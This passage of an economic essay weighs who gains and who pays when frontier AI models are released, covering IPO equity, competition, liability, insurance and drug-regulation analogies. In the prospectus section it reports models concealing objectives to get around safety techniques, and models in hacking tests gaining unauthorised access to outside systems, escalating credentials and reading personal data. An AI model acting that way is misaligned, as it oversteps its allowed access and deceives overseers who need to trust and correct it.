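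Anthropic's staff of about 5,300 held equity worth $232 billion, according to Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. Figures in the prospectus give a similar total. Employees had about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91 and 1.1 billion other share awards, together worth about $235 billion at $83 a share. This equity is unevenly spread. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have more than $10 million each and 600 early employees have more than $100 million each.

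| Who gains | Total | Per head |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders (shares) | $142 billion | $20 billion |
| Anthropic's staff (shares and options) | $232 billion | $44 million |
| Amazon and Google (shares in Anthropic) | $316 billion | |
| American users of all AI tools (surplus per year, March 2026) | $172 billion | $1,494 on average, about $138 for the median user |

Critics are right that AI developers' employees gain far more per person than users do. The average employee's shares are worth about 29,000 times what the average American user gains from AI in a year. Share prices reflect many years of expected profit, so comparing them with one year of user gains overstates the gap, but even with ten years of gains the ratio would be about 2,900.

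Defenders have a good case on total benefits, at least for those that have already arrived. Every 16 months, American users gain as much from AI as Anthropic's staff hold in shares. But at that rate, users would need more than six years to match the value of the whole company, and another five to match that of OpenAI as well, which investors valued at $852 billion earlier in 2026. These comparisons also set users' gains from every developer's products against the shares of single companies. To show that outsiders will gain more over the long run, defenders need American users' gains to grow, or need to add the gains of businesses and of users abroad.

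Nordhaus's figure of 2.2% gives some idea of how much growth that means. If Anthropic kept that share of the benefit it creates, and its future profits are worth $1.1 trillion today, the total benefit would be worth $50 trillion. A permanent 4.5% rise in world output would be worth about that much, assuming world output of $100 trillion a year and a discount rate of 9%. This would be a huge effect for one company, though not an absurd one for AI as a whole. If the total benefit were instead $5 trillion, the company would keep more than a fifth of it.

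The shares may also be overpriced. Gerry Tsoukalas of Oxford's business school told Newsweek that the valuation assumes Anthropic "wins at absolutely everything". If he is right, part of what early shareholders make by selling comes from buyers overpaying, some of them ordinary savers, rather than from AI's benefit. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering.

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity in the company to philanthropic causes, though the prospectus describes the pledges as voluntary and not legally binding. If the founders keep them, about $114 billion will go to causes of their choosing and each founder will still have around $4 billion. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company also put 5% of its shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into a public benefit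 fund. Gifts on this scale would move a good deal of the benefit to outsiders. They would not necessarily make a founder less eager to release a model, because a founder who plans to give money away may still want more of it to give.

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it announced that its non-profit foundation held about 26% of its shares, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the rest. It has raised a lot of money since then, which will have diluted those stakes.

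### One release is different from the whole industry

All of these comparisons cover AI in general, or everything one company will ever sell, but the benefit share in the release formula covers a single model. A developer can keep a large share of the benefit from one model even when the industry keeps very little of the benefit from AI overall.

Suppose a developer releases a model that makes AI worth $10 billion a year more to people who already use good models. They pay the developer $6 billion a year for it, $5 billion of which they used to pay its rivals. Ignoring running costs, users gain $9 billion, the developer gains $6 billion and the rivals lose $5 billion. Developers as a group keep a tenth of the benefit, while the developer that released the model gains an amount equal to 60% of it. If the new model were only slightly better than the old ones, that developer's gain could exceed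 the benefit to the world.

A developer gains much more from a release that captures a rival's customers than from one that mostly replaces its own product. How often releases win customers from rivals is an open empirical question. Egan and colleagues tracked the card payments of 174 million American consumers up to April 2026 and found that subscribers switch more around major model releases. Only 20% to 45% of an AI company's subscribers are still paying a year later, so there are many customers to win. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a less clear pattern among software developers and businesses that pay by usage. New models in Anthropic's Sonnet line mainly took demand from earlier Sonnet models, while successful models from Google and xAI did not immediately draw users away from rivals.

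Critics can therefore make a better argument than the one about oligarchs. Even if users get nearly all the benefit of AI, competition for customers may give each developer a strong private reason to release its next model.

### Will the market stay competitive?

Egan and colleagues expect consumers to keep capturing much of the surplus. Only 2.9% of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, and nearly all of those paid $30 a month or less. Consumers care about price, and they like AI in general much more than they like any one provider. As the leading models have become more alike, people have come to treat them as substitutes, which limits what any company can charge.

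Prices for business customers support the same conclusion. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of 2023's state-of-the-art performance had fallen roughly a thousandfold by the end of 2025, and that the most popular model usually kept its lead for only a few months. Open-source models, whose weights anyone may download and run, cost about 90% less than closed models of equal measured ability. Dozens of companies compete to run them, so a closed developer that raises its prices too far may lose customers.

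Open-source models had less than 30% of usage. Most customers were paying about ten times as much for a closed model that scored no better than an open one on tests. They may be getting reliability or quality that the tests don't measure, but their willingness to pay more shows that closed developers have some power over price. Most businesses that used several models also relied on one of them for more than 90% of their usage.

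The economic consultancy Fideres is more pessimistic. It points out in *The AI boom is following a familiar script* that most of today's dominant technology platforms began in crowded, competitive markets that later shrank to one or two companies. It calculates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini together went from about 85% of consumer usage in 2025 to 91% in 2026. This is weak evidence of monopoly, since three companies with 91% of a market can still compete hard, and the order among them has been changing. By August 2026 OpenAI was falling behind Anthropic, according to Wheatley's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026). The OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) does find that sales are more concentrated where AI innovation is more concentrated, and that companies with AI-related patents tend to raise their markups faster.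 These are correlations, and strong companies may just file more patents.

The optimists' forecast has an important exception. Egan and colleagues say a provider could gain market power if its models reached a quality that rivals could not match. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI systems improve AI systems, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If the plan worked for one developer well before the others, today's evidence about interchangeable chatbots would be of little use in predicting prices. That developer's share of the benefit would then rise as its models became more powerful and perhaps more dangerous.

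Competition among the firms that use AI also affects who gains. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models firms that must pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. In the model, large firms adopt first and gain market share, then lose some of it as smaller firms adopt. In the accounting firm example, clients might wait years for lower fees while the biggest firms kept the savings.

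### When AI replaces workers

Suppose a company pays someone $80,000 a year for work that a model could do at a running cost of $5,000. If several developers sell such a model, competition pushes its price toward $5,000, and most of the $75,000 saving goes to employers and then to their customers. If only one developer sells it, that developer can charge just under $80,000 and keep nearly all of the saving.

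Whether there is a benefit to share depends on what happens to the worker. If the worker moves to an equally good job, they produce something new, and society is richer by about $75,000. If they never find another job, society has the same output as before and has spent $5,000 on computing, while the worker has lost $80,000. A monopoly developer would still make its $75,000, but all of that profit would come out of the income of an outsider, the worker.

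Falling wages are the main way Krugman could turn out to be right even if chatbots stay cheap. Consumer surplus would keep growing while wages fell, and surveys that ask people how much they would accept to give up AI would not measure the loss. Carollo and colleagues found that AI's effects on American jobs were small and mixed as of mid-2026, so this has not yet happened on a large scale.

### Do public benefit corporations behave differently?

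Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must consider more than shareholders' returns. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of Anthropic's board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a special share that carries no right to profits.

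None of this reduces the fraction of the benefit that reaches shareholders. But it could change the decision to release by making the directors count other people's gains and losses, which the critics' argument assumes they ignore. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the shares for this reason. Investors would do so only if they expected the directors' duty to cost them money at some point.

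But the duty is hard to enforce. Delaware law lets directors decide how to strike the balance, and only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue them for striking it badly, so a hospital that criminals attacked using the company's model could not sue on those grounds. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks more like a body for good governance than one devoted to AI safety.

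Lévesque, a law professor writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compared three corporate structures in November 2026. Google's parent company is an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI began as a non-profit, then capped its investors' profits, and later became a public benefit corporation. Anthropic combines that form with its trust. She concludes that under all three structures, companies favour money when it conflicts with their mission, largely because training and running models costs so much that they must keep investors willing to pay.

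Her explanation fits the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have depended on outside capital more than almost any companies before them. It fits less well with Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it could have sold widely. That decision alone can't settle the question, because the company may also have had commercial reasons for it. A clearer test would be whether the directors turn down a release that would be profitable for the company and risky mainly for other people.

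## Who pays when a dangerous system is released

Premise 2 of the critics' argument is that developers bear a small share of the harm when a danger is missed. This depends on how large the harm is, how many people it falls on, and whether the victims can prove who caused it. A developer might pay for nearly all the harm from one death but almost none of the harm from a pandemic.

### When victims sue

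In November 2025, seven families filed lawsuits alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, as AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) recounts. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI, which also faces more than a dozen private suits, says it has industry-leading protections for young users.

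These plaintiffs have advantages that many other victims of AI will lack. The person harmed was using the product, a record of the conversation may survive, and the injury is serious enough to justify hiring a lawyer. Even so, some victims never sue, and some who do will lose. If a chatbot seriously harms 100 people, 30 of them go to court, and half of those recover their full losses, the developer pays for 15% of the harm, plus its own legal fees.

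Copyright owners have done better, partly because American law sets minimum damages for each copied work, so they need not prove what the copying cost them, and partly because thousands of them can sue as a group. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which its insurance did not fully cover. The settlement was large for a young company, but it equaled about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given indemnities, or promises to cover other parties' losses, with no upper limit. These protect only the parties that negotiated them.

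A developer faces much less legal risk when its model contributes a little to each of many crimes. The $19.2 billion a year of account theft that Anterola and colleagues estimate, for example, is spread over about 1.9 million victims, who lose $10,000 each. Hardly any of them will learn which model wrote the message that fooled them, and proving it would cost more than they lost. The developer could afford to pay for this harm but will probably pay for almost none of it, so premise 2 can hold even for ordinary crime.

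### Lost customers and new rules

Customers can punish a developer without going to court by taking their business elsewhere. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, notes that Anthropic depends on a small number of customers and distribution channels for much of its revenue, and that losing even one large customer could hurt it. But customers leave mainly over harm to themselves. A bank has more reason to change suppliers if a faulty model leaks its records than if criminals use the same model to attack a hospital.

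Anthropic also warned investors that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on all of them. This gives each company a reason to worry about accidents, but a careless company still passes some of the cost to its rivals. Suppose an accident costs the industry $100 billion in lost sales and new compliance work, split by market share. If the developer that caused it has a fifth of the market, it loses $20 billion and its competitors lose the other $80 billion.

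Fines are small so far. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI safety, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, proposes heavier civil penalties that would be tied to a company's global revenue and rise for repeat offenders. At the third-quarter rate, one percent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be $680 million.

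### Why liability stops at the company's assets

Suppose a terrorist group uses a newly released model to make a virus, the resulting pandemic does $10 trillion of damage, and the victims sue the developer. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States even more, $16 trillion.

People who sue a developer must first show that it failed in a duty to take care. The developer cannot defend itself just by showing that every other developer did the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court compared the price of a radio with the value of the cargo lost without it and found that the tug should have had one. By analogy, a developer that skipped a cheap safety filter could lose.

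Next, the plaintiffs must prove that the failure caused the pandemic. The terrorists may have used three different models and a shelf of published papers. If they downloaded the weights, the developer has no record of what they asked. The developer will also argue that it didn't make the virus and the terrorists did. Kierans and colleagues want courts to treat AI companies like nuclear operators, who remain liable for harm by third parties if their own security was inadequate. The European Union planned a directive on AI liability that would have let courts presume causation in some cases, but abandoned it in early 2025.

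Even if the victims win on every point, their judgment is against the company, not its owners. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but not their other property. A founder who sold shares before the disaster would ordinarily keep the money.

If a disaster does $10 trillion of damage and the developer can pay only $500 billion, the other $9.5 trillion, or 95%, falls on the victims and on the taxpayers who fund hospitals and relief. A company that cannot pay everything a court could order it to pay is called judgment-proof, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it. This developer would pay the same $500 billion for a disaster of $1 trillion as for one of $100 trillion.

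Even $500 billion is a generous estimate of what victims could collect. Anthropic's stock market value of about $1.1 trillion is based mostly on profits that investors expect in future, and those would disappear once the company had helped to cause a pandemic. Victims would also have to share what was left with lenders and with the cloud companies to which Anthropic owes future payments. The owners would still lose the whole $1.1 trillion, equal to 11% of the damage, though little of it would reach the victims. So a valuable company has more reason to be careful than its payments to victims suggest, and much more reason than a company close to bankruptcy.

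Insurance might fill the gap. An insurer that has to pay for accidents will inspect its customers and charge the dangerous ones more, as insurers do with boilers and cars. But AI Frontiers argues that insurers cannot cover an AI catastrophe, because they have no stable record of past losses from which to set a price, and one event could exceed the capital of any single insurer. Insurers already seem to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies (Jergler, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, July 2026). Anthropic admits that its own insurance may not be sufficient (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*).

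The table shows how these limits affect a decision to release. It assumes a developer that gets 5% of the benefit, can pay up to $500 billion, and loses nothing except what a court makes it pay. Each multiple is the odds of danger the developer would accept divided by the odds society should accept, so the developer is too bold when the multiple is above 1 and too cautious when it is below 1.

| Damage | Harm share if liability is certain | Multiple of society's odds | Harm share if liability has a 10% chance | Multiple of society's odds |
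|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 billion (Hurricane Katrina) | 100% | 0.05 | 10% | 0.5 |
| $1 trillion | 50% | 0.1 | 5% | 1 |
| $10 trillion | 5% | 1 | 0.5% | 10 |
| $100 trillion | 0.5% | 10 | 0.05% | 100 |

In the $10 trillion case with certain liability, the developer pays for only 5% of the harm, but it still has the right incentive because it also gets only 5% of the benefit. The victims still have a strong complaint about fairness. If liability is uncertain and victims have only a one-in-ten chance of winning, the developer becomes too bold at $1 trillion of damage instead of $10 trillion.

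If a released system kills everyone, nobody is left to sue or to pay damages. The courts then can't make the developer bear any of the harm, whatever the law provides. The developer's main selfish reason for caution is that its own people would die too.

### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic's prospectus describes how a catastrophe might affect the developer. By Ortutay's count, 93 of its 335 pages are risk factors. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, found that the section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It says safety measures may not keep up with its models' abilities. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction,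 the Pentagon*, the company adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives.

Some of the disclosures concern past incidents. Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. Mills reports that in one incident a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

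Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing treats all these harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, works with the charity Oxfam on a register of AI risks, which has 103 entries and records who was harmed. He mentions a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker employed to label traumatic content. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on how its products might harm everyone else.

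Securities law requires a company to warn the people who buy its shares, so harms that will never reach them don't naturally belong in a prospectus. Chakravorti accepts this, but argues that Anthropic has a further duty because it is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects, and he says its disclosures so far describe effort, not results. His examples are weaker evidence about Anthropic because they don't involve its products, but they do show that people with no stake in a system can be harmed by its errors.

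### Where the law draws the line

Legal definitions of catastrophe start at losses far smaller than those that would exhaust a developer's money. SB 53 requires large developers to plan for risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A draft federal bill that Anthropic pitched to Congress in 2026 uses nearly the same figures. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damages. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's controls.

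A company able to pay $500 billion could pay for 500 disasters of $1 billion each. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone exceeded $1 billion. SB 53 also counts the damage from each incident separately, so $19 billion of account fraud spread over 1.9 million thefts would not qualify. Several developers disclosed in summer 2026 that AI agents had broken into or probed other people's systems, but by mid-October no reported incident appeared to have reached the draft bill's threshold, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic推AI安全法案* (2026).

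The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers in the draft bill. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that independent evaluators, whom developers may pay, would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment that found an imminent risk. A model that might help terrorists make a virus in two years could be very dangerous without being an imminent risk. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now. Anthropic told critics that it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

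These thresholds do not determine who pays for any harm. The draft was based on Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which says that following federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law. If Congress kept that principle, victims could still sue a company that had passed every federal check.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when one frontier developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the others should have to cover the excess. Each would contribute according to how risky it is, measured by factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. When an insurance company fails, American states similarly make the surviving insurers contribute to its unpaid claims.

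Suppose five developers could each pay $500 billion. After the $10 trillion pandemic, victims would collect $2.5 trillion, or 25% of their losses, instead of $500 billion. But the developer that released the model would still lose only $500 billion. Its harm share would remain 5%, so a selfish developer facing this decision alone would release at the same odds as before.

The proposal has to rely on the other four companies. If the model has a 2% chance of causing the pandemic, each of them expects to lose $10 billion when their rival releases it. Together they would gain from spending up to $40 billion to make it safe. Friedman expects them to monitor each other, agree on safety practices and share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, which companies now have little reason to give away.

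This assumes that rivals can find out how dangerous a model is before release and can act on it. Rivals that do so might also face antitrust suits like the one that AI subscribers filed in September, and Friedman suggests that the statute include an explicit antitrust exemption. His measures of risk are mostly measures of size, so a large developer with excellent safety tests could owe more than a small reckless one. The five companies might also be unable to pay, since a pandemic that began with one company's model would probably reduce the value of them all.

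He also considers whether companies would take more risks if rivals paid for their failures. His simplest answer is to make the responsible company use up its own funds first. He hesitates because bankruptcy could destroy a company that was about to make a safety breakthrough, or send its staff and technology to someone less careful. He also acknowledges that the scheme does nothing if courts rarely hold developers liable.

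### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds already pay for damage from hurricanes and earthquakes. AI Frontiers published a proposal for an AI version, in which investors would put money into a separate legal entity that would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors an annual return. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would use the money to pay for damage, and the investors would lose it. An independent index of safety practices would set part of the return, so safer developers would pay less.

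The article estimates that investors would want 10% to 14% a year. It assumes an expected annual loss of 2%, then adds four to six times that because the risk is new and hard to judge. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The market might later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion.

$500 million would cover only 0.005% of $10 trillion in damage, and $5 billion only 0.05%, so these bonds would barely change what victims of a catastrophe receive. They would also do little at first to change a developer's incentives. A company that halved its payment by becoming safer would save $5 million a year, which Anthropic earned in less than an hour in the third quarter of 2026. A regulator could make the discount for safety worth having by requiring far more cover.

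The bonds might be more useful as a source of information. If nobody would buy them at a plausible price, that would suggest the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But the price would not include the risk of extinction, because investors would lose everything in that case whether or not they held the bonds. The price would also depend on what triggers a payment. Waiting for a court judgment is accurate but slow, while using a measurable event, such as an AI acquiring more than a certain amount of resources on its own, is faster but may cause a payment at the wrong time.

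### Punishing near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil observes that courts cannot punish a company after a catastrophe too large for it to pay for, but can punish it for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he therefore proposes punitive damages (damages beyond what the victim lost) for these near misses. Their size would depend on the larger harm the developer risked.

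Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a near miss that does $100 million of damage, and a 0.01% chance of causing the $10 trillion pandemic. The developer could not pay for $9.5 trillion of the pandemic's damage, so releasing the model causes an average of $950 million of harm that no court could collect for. After a near miss, a court would add $95 billion in punitive damages, because a 1% chance of paying $95 billion also costs the developer $950 million on average. The developer's expected payments would then equal the expected harm, raising its harm share to 100%.

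This is the only one of the three proposals that could make a developer pay in advance for risking extinction. But it works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. A company with $500 billion can pay the full amount only if near misses are at least 19 times as likely as the $10 trillion pandemic. If we value each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, and near misses would have to be 160,000 times as likely. An AI that hid its aims until nobody could stop it might cause no near misses beforehand.

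Courts would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. When the Anthropic model broke into an outside system during a test, the system's owner may have lost little, but experts could easily disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how close the incident came to something terrible. Weil's proposal would also need substantial changes to American law. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and in 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. The award in the example is 950 times the ordinary damages.

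### What more liability would discourage

Anthropic warned investors that its own public statements about AI risk might be "used against us in litigation". A developer that fears this may test less thoroughly or keep fewer records. Kierans and colleagues believe instead that good records reduce a company's legal risk by helping it prove that it took care, and they cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on whether the records show that the company fixed the dangers it found or released the model anyway.

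Liability can also stop releases that would have been good for the world. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of bringing $10 billion of benefit and a 10% chance of doing $20 billion of harm. Releasing it would bring the world an expected net benefit of $7 billion. But if the developer gets only 5% of the benefit, with the rest going to outsiders, and must pay for all of the harm, it expects to lose about $1.6 billion and holds the model back. Making the developer pay for all of the harm would correct its incentives only if it also received all of the benefit, or if somebody paid it for the part it could not collect.

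The businesses that use AI have a similar problem. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that companies may hold off adopting AI if they cannot get insurance, and proposes government measures to develop an insurance market. A hospital that cannot insure its use of a diagnostic model might decide not to use the model, even if it would save more patients than it harmed.

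One way to limit these losses is to cap liability, as the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 does for the American nuclear industry. The cap for an accident is the amount of insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, and companies can invest without risking everything. But, as Kierans and colleagues point out, the cap does not limit the harm itself. For the largest accidents, it reduces the share of the harm that the operator pays for, whereas critics of AI developers want to raise that share.

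The rule from the tugboat case might do better in theory. If a court weighed everyone's benefits and risks and held a developer liable only for unreasonable releases, the developer could release the $10 billion model without fear of damages. The penalty for an unreasonable release would only need to exceed the developer's gain from it, and $500 billion would often be enough. But the developer would have to expect that victims could prove their case, and courts usually consider whether a defendant should have taken a particular precaution, such as carrying a radio, and seldom whether it should have released a product at all.

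## Who pays when a safe system is held back

When a safe system is held back, outsiders lose whatever part of the benefit the developer would not have kept. This counts against premise 3 of the critics' argument, that developers bear most of the loss from a false alarm. In March 2026, a month without any AI tools would have cost American users about $14 billion, probably several times what they paid for them.

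The premise is closer to the truth when the developer has rivals. If the developer in the earlier $10 billion example, which won most of its sales from rivals, holds its model back for a year, it loses $6 billion, equal to 60% of the world's net loss. Users still lose more, at $9 billion.

### Altman's case for accepting some harm

In an interview with Politico in October 2026, Sam Altman defended faster release, saying the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he would not trade those benefits for a promise of no hacks, scams or misuse. He also rejected the view that AI is so dangerous that one company should hold it and share out the gains. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) reports that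 he expects people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. But he does not accept "the really catastrophic risks", including a serious loss of control to AI.

Altman is right that some harm is worth accepting. A developer that accepted none would release nothing, and a model that brings $100 of benefit for every dollar lost to scams is worth having even if the scams are certain. But one model can bring both everyday benefits and a chance of catastrophe. Comparing its good uses with its bad ones isn't enough to decide whether to release a model with a 2% chance of causing the disasters Altman excludes.

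Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, took Altman to mean "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful". Altman does have an interest in release, which is a good reason to check his claim about benefits. But we can't infer from that interest who would lose if OpenAI held a safe model back.

### The drug lag

Economists have studied the harm from excessive caution most thoroughly in medicine. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, the US Congress required companies to prove that a new drug worked before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could approve it. The economist Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit analysis of the law in 1973. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, he compared consumers' gains from the law keeping ineffective drugs off the market with their losses from effective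 drugs never reaching it.

The number of new drugs fell from about 43 a year in the decade before the law to 16 a year in the decade after, according to Econlib, an online economics library. Critics began to speak of a "drug lag". Peltzman concluded that, on balance, the law cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on every prescription, according to a summary quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist.

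The fall from 43 to 16 is weaker evidence than it looks because the law may not have caused all of it. Economists later used Britain's drug industry as a comparison to separate the effect of American regulation from other causes. Peltzman's net figure is more useful because it includes the benefit of the bad drugs the law stopped. By his estimate, the loss falls on patients and whoever pays for their prescriptions, as defenders of faster release would expect.

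*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan 2023) examines two cases in which the FDA eased its requirements. After 2017, lower barriers for generic drugs brought in more competitors and reduced prices. This discouraged some innovation, but the gain to consumers outweighed that loss. Mulligan calls the net benefits of faster vaccine approval in 2020 unprecedented. Those vaccines still went through large trials, so they are evidence for faster testing and review more than for skipping tests.

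### How the best error rate depends on the disease

A drug trial normally has to keep the chance of passing a useless drug to 2.5% or less. Statisticians call that error a false positive, but in the terms used here for AI it is a miss, and rejecting a drug that works is a false alarm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that the usual error rates came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where wrongly rejecting a good product does far less damage.

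Under the release formula, one rate can't suit every disease. Suppose a drug's side effects would take a month of healthy life from each patient if the drug doesn't work. If it would give dying patients five extra months when it does work, they should take it unless the chance that it is useless is above 83%. Patients with a milder illness, who would gain only two extra weeks, should refuse it once that chance is above about a third.

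Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat worked this out for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States in the published version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019). They put a number on the harm to health from approving a useless drug with side effects and from rejecting a good one. They also counted the harm to patients in the trial, some of whom get an ineffective treatment while it runs. Then they looked for the trial size and pass mark that would do the least expected harm to present and future patients. The table gives their results for two cancers, and the 2015 version's results for two other diseases.

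| Disease | Best chance of passing a useless drug |
|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23.9% to 27.8% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% |
| Prostate cancer | 1.2% to 1.5% |

By this reckoning, the standard 2.5% false-positive rate is about ten times too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. The ranking by severity is more reliable than the exact numbers, which are sensitive to assumptions. In a later application of the method to advanced cancers, raising the assumed chance that a new drug doesn't work from 65% to 80% cut the best rate for brain cancer from 48% to 19%. The FDA has moved a little toward more flexible standards. Its 2026 draft guidance would let companies use some trial designs that are not tied to a fixed false-positive rate, if the agency agrees, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods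 in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026).

A single release threshold for all AI would go wrong in the same way, since a tool for diagnosing fatal diseases should have a higher threshold than a tool for writing advertisements. Setting the threshold is harder for AI than for drugs, partly because one general-purpose model can do both jobs. The risks also fall on different people. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the people who take it, and a dying patient can choose to accept them, whereas a model that helps somebody make a virus endangers people who never used it or agreed to the risk.

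### Why nobody can name the patients harmed by delay

In 1976 the FDA approved a swine flu vaccine that prevented influenza but left a small number of people temporarily paralysed. Doctors could connect each person's diagnosis to a date of injury. A Hoover Institution essay strongly critical of precautionary regulation contrasts these people with patients who suffer because a useful drug comes late. If 10,000 people die of a disease while regulators consider a drug that would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, the delay caused 1,000 of them. But no doctor can identify those 1,000 people, and their families correctly attribute the deaths to the disease.

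The essay quotes Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could find no case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug. Hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. Drug companies seldom complain in public either, because they need the agency's goodwill for their next product. AIDS activists were an exception, watching the FDA closely and publicising its delays.

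An official in this position gets much of the blame for a miss and hardly any credit for the benefits of a good approval, so in the release formula h is large compared with b. A selfish developer has the opposite problem. If Congress moved release decisions from AI companies to an agency, the decisions might go from too bold to too cautious.

But people spared by a correct refusal are just as hard to identify as those harmed by a delay. The FDA had not approved thalidomide, and most of the Americans this protected never knew it. Victims of a harmful release are also less visible for AI than for drugs, since most victims of AI-assisted fraud will never learn that a model was involved. The public may therefore push developers toward caution after a spectacular accident but overlook both the fraud that a release makes easier and the benefits that a delay postpones.

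### Two measured benefits

Researchers have measured some of AI's benefits, though TechSpot complains that concrete benefits are hard to list, that many have been small and experimental, and that a cure for cancer may come too late. Promised cures and predicted catastrophes are both a poor basis for a release decision until somebody estimates how likely they are.

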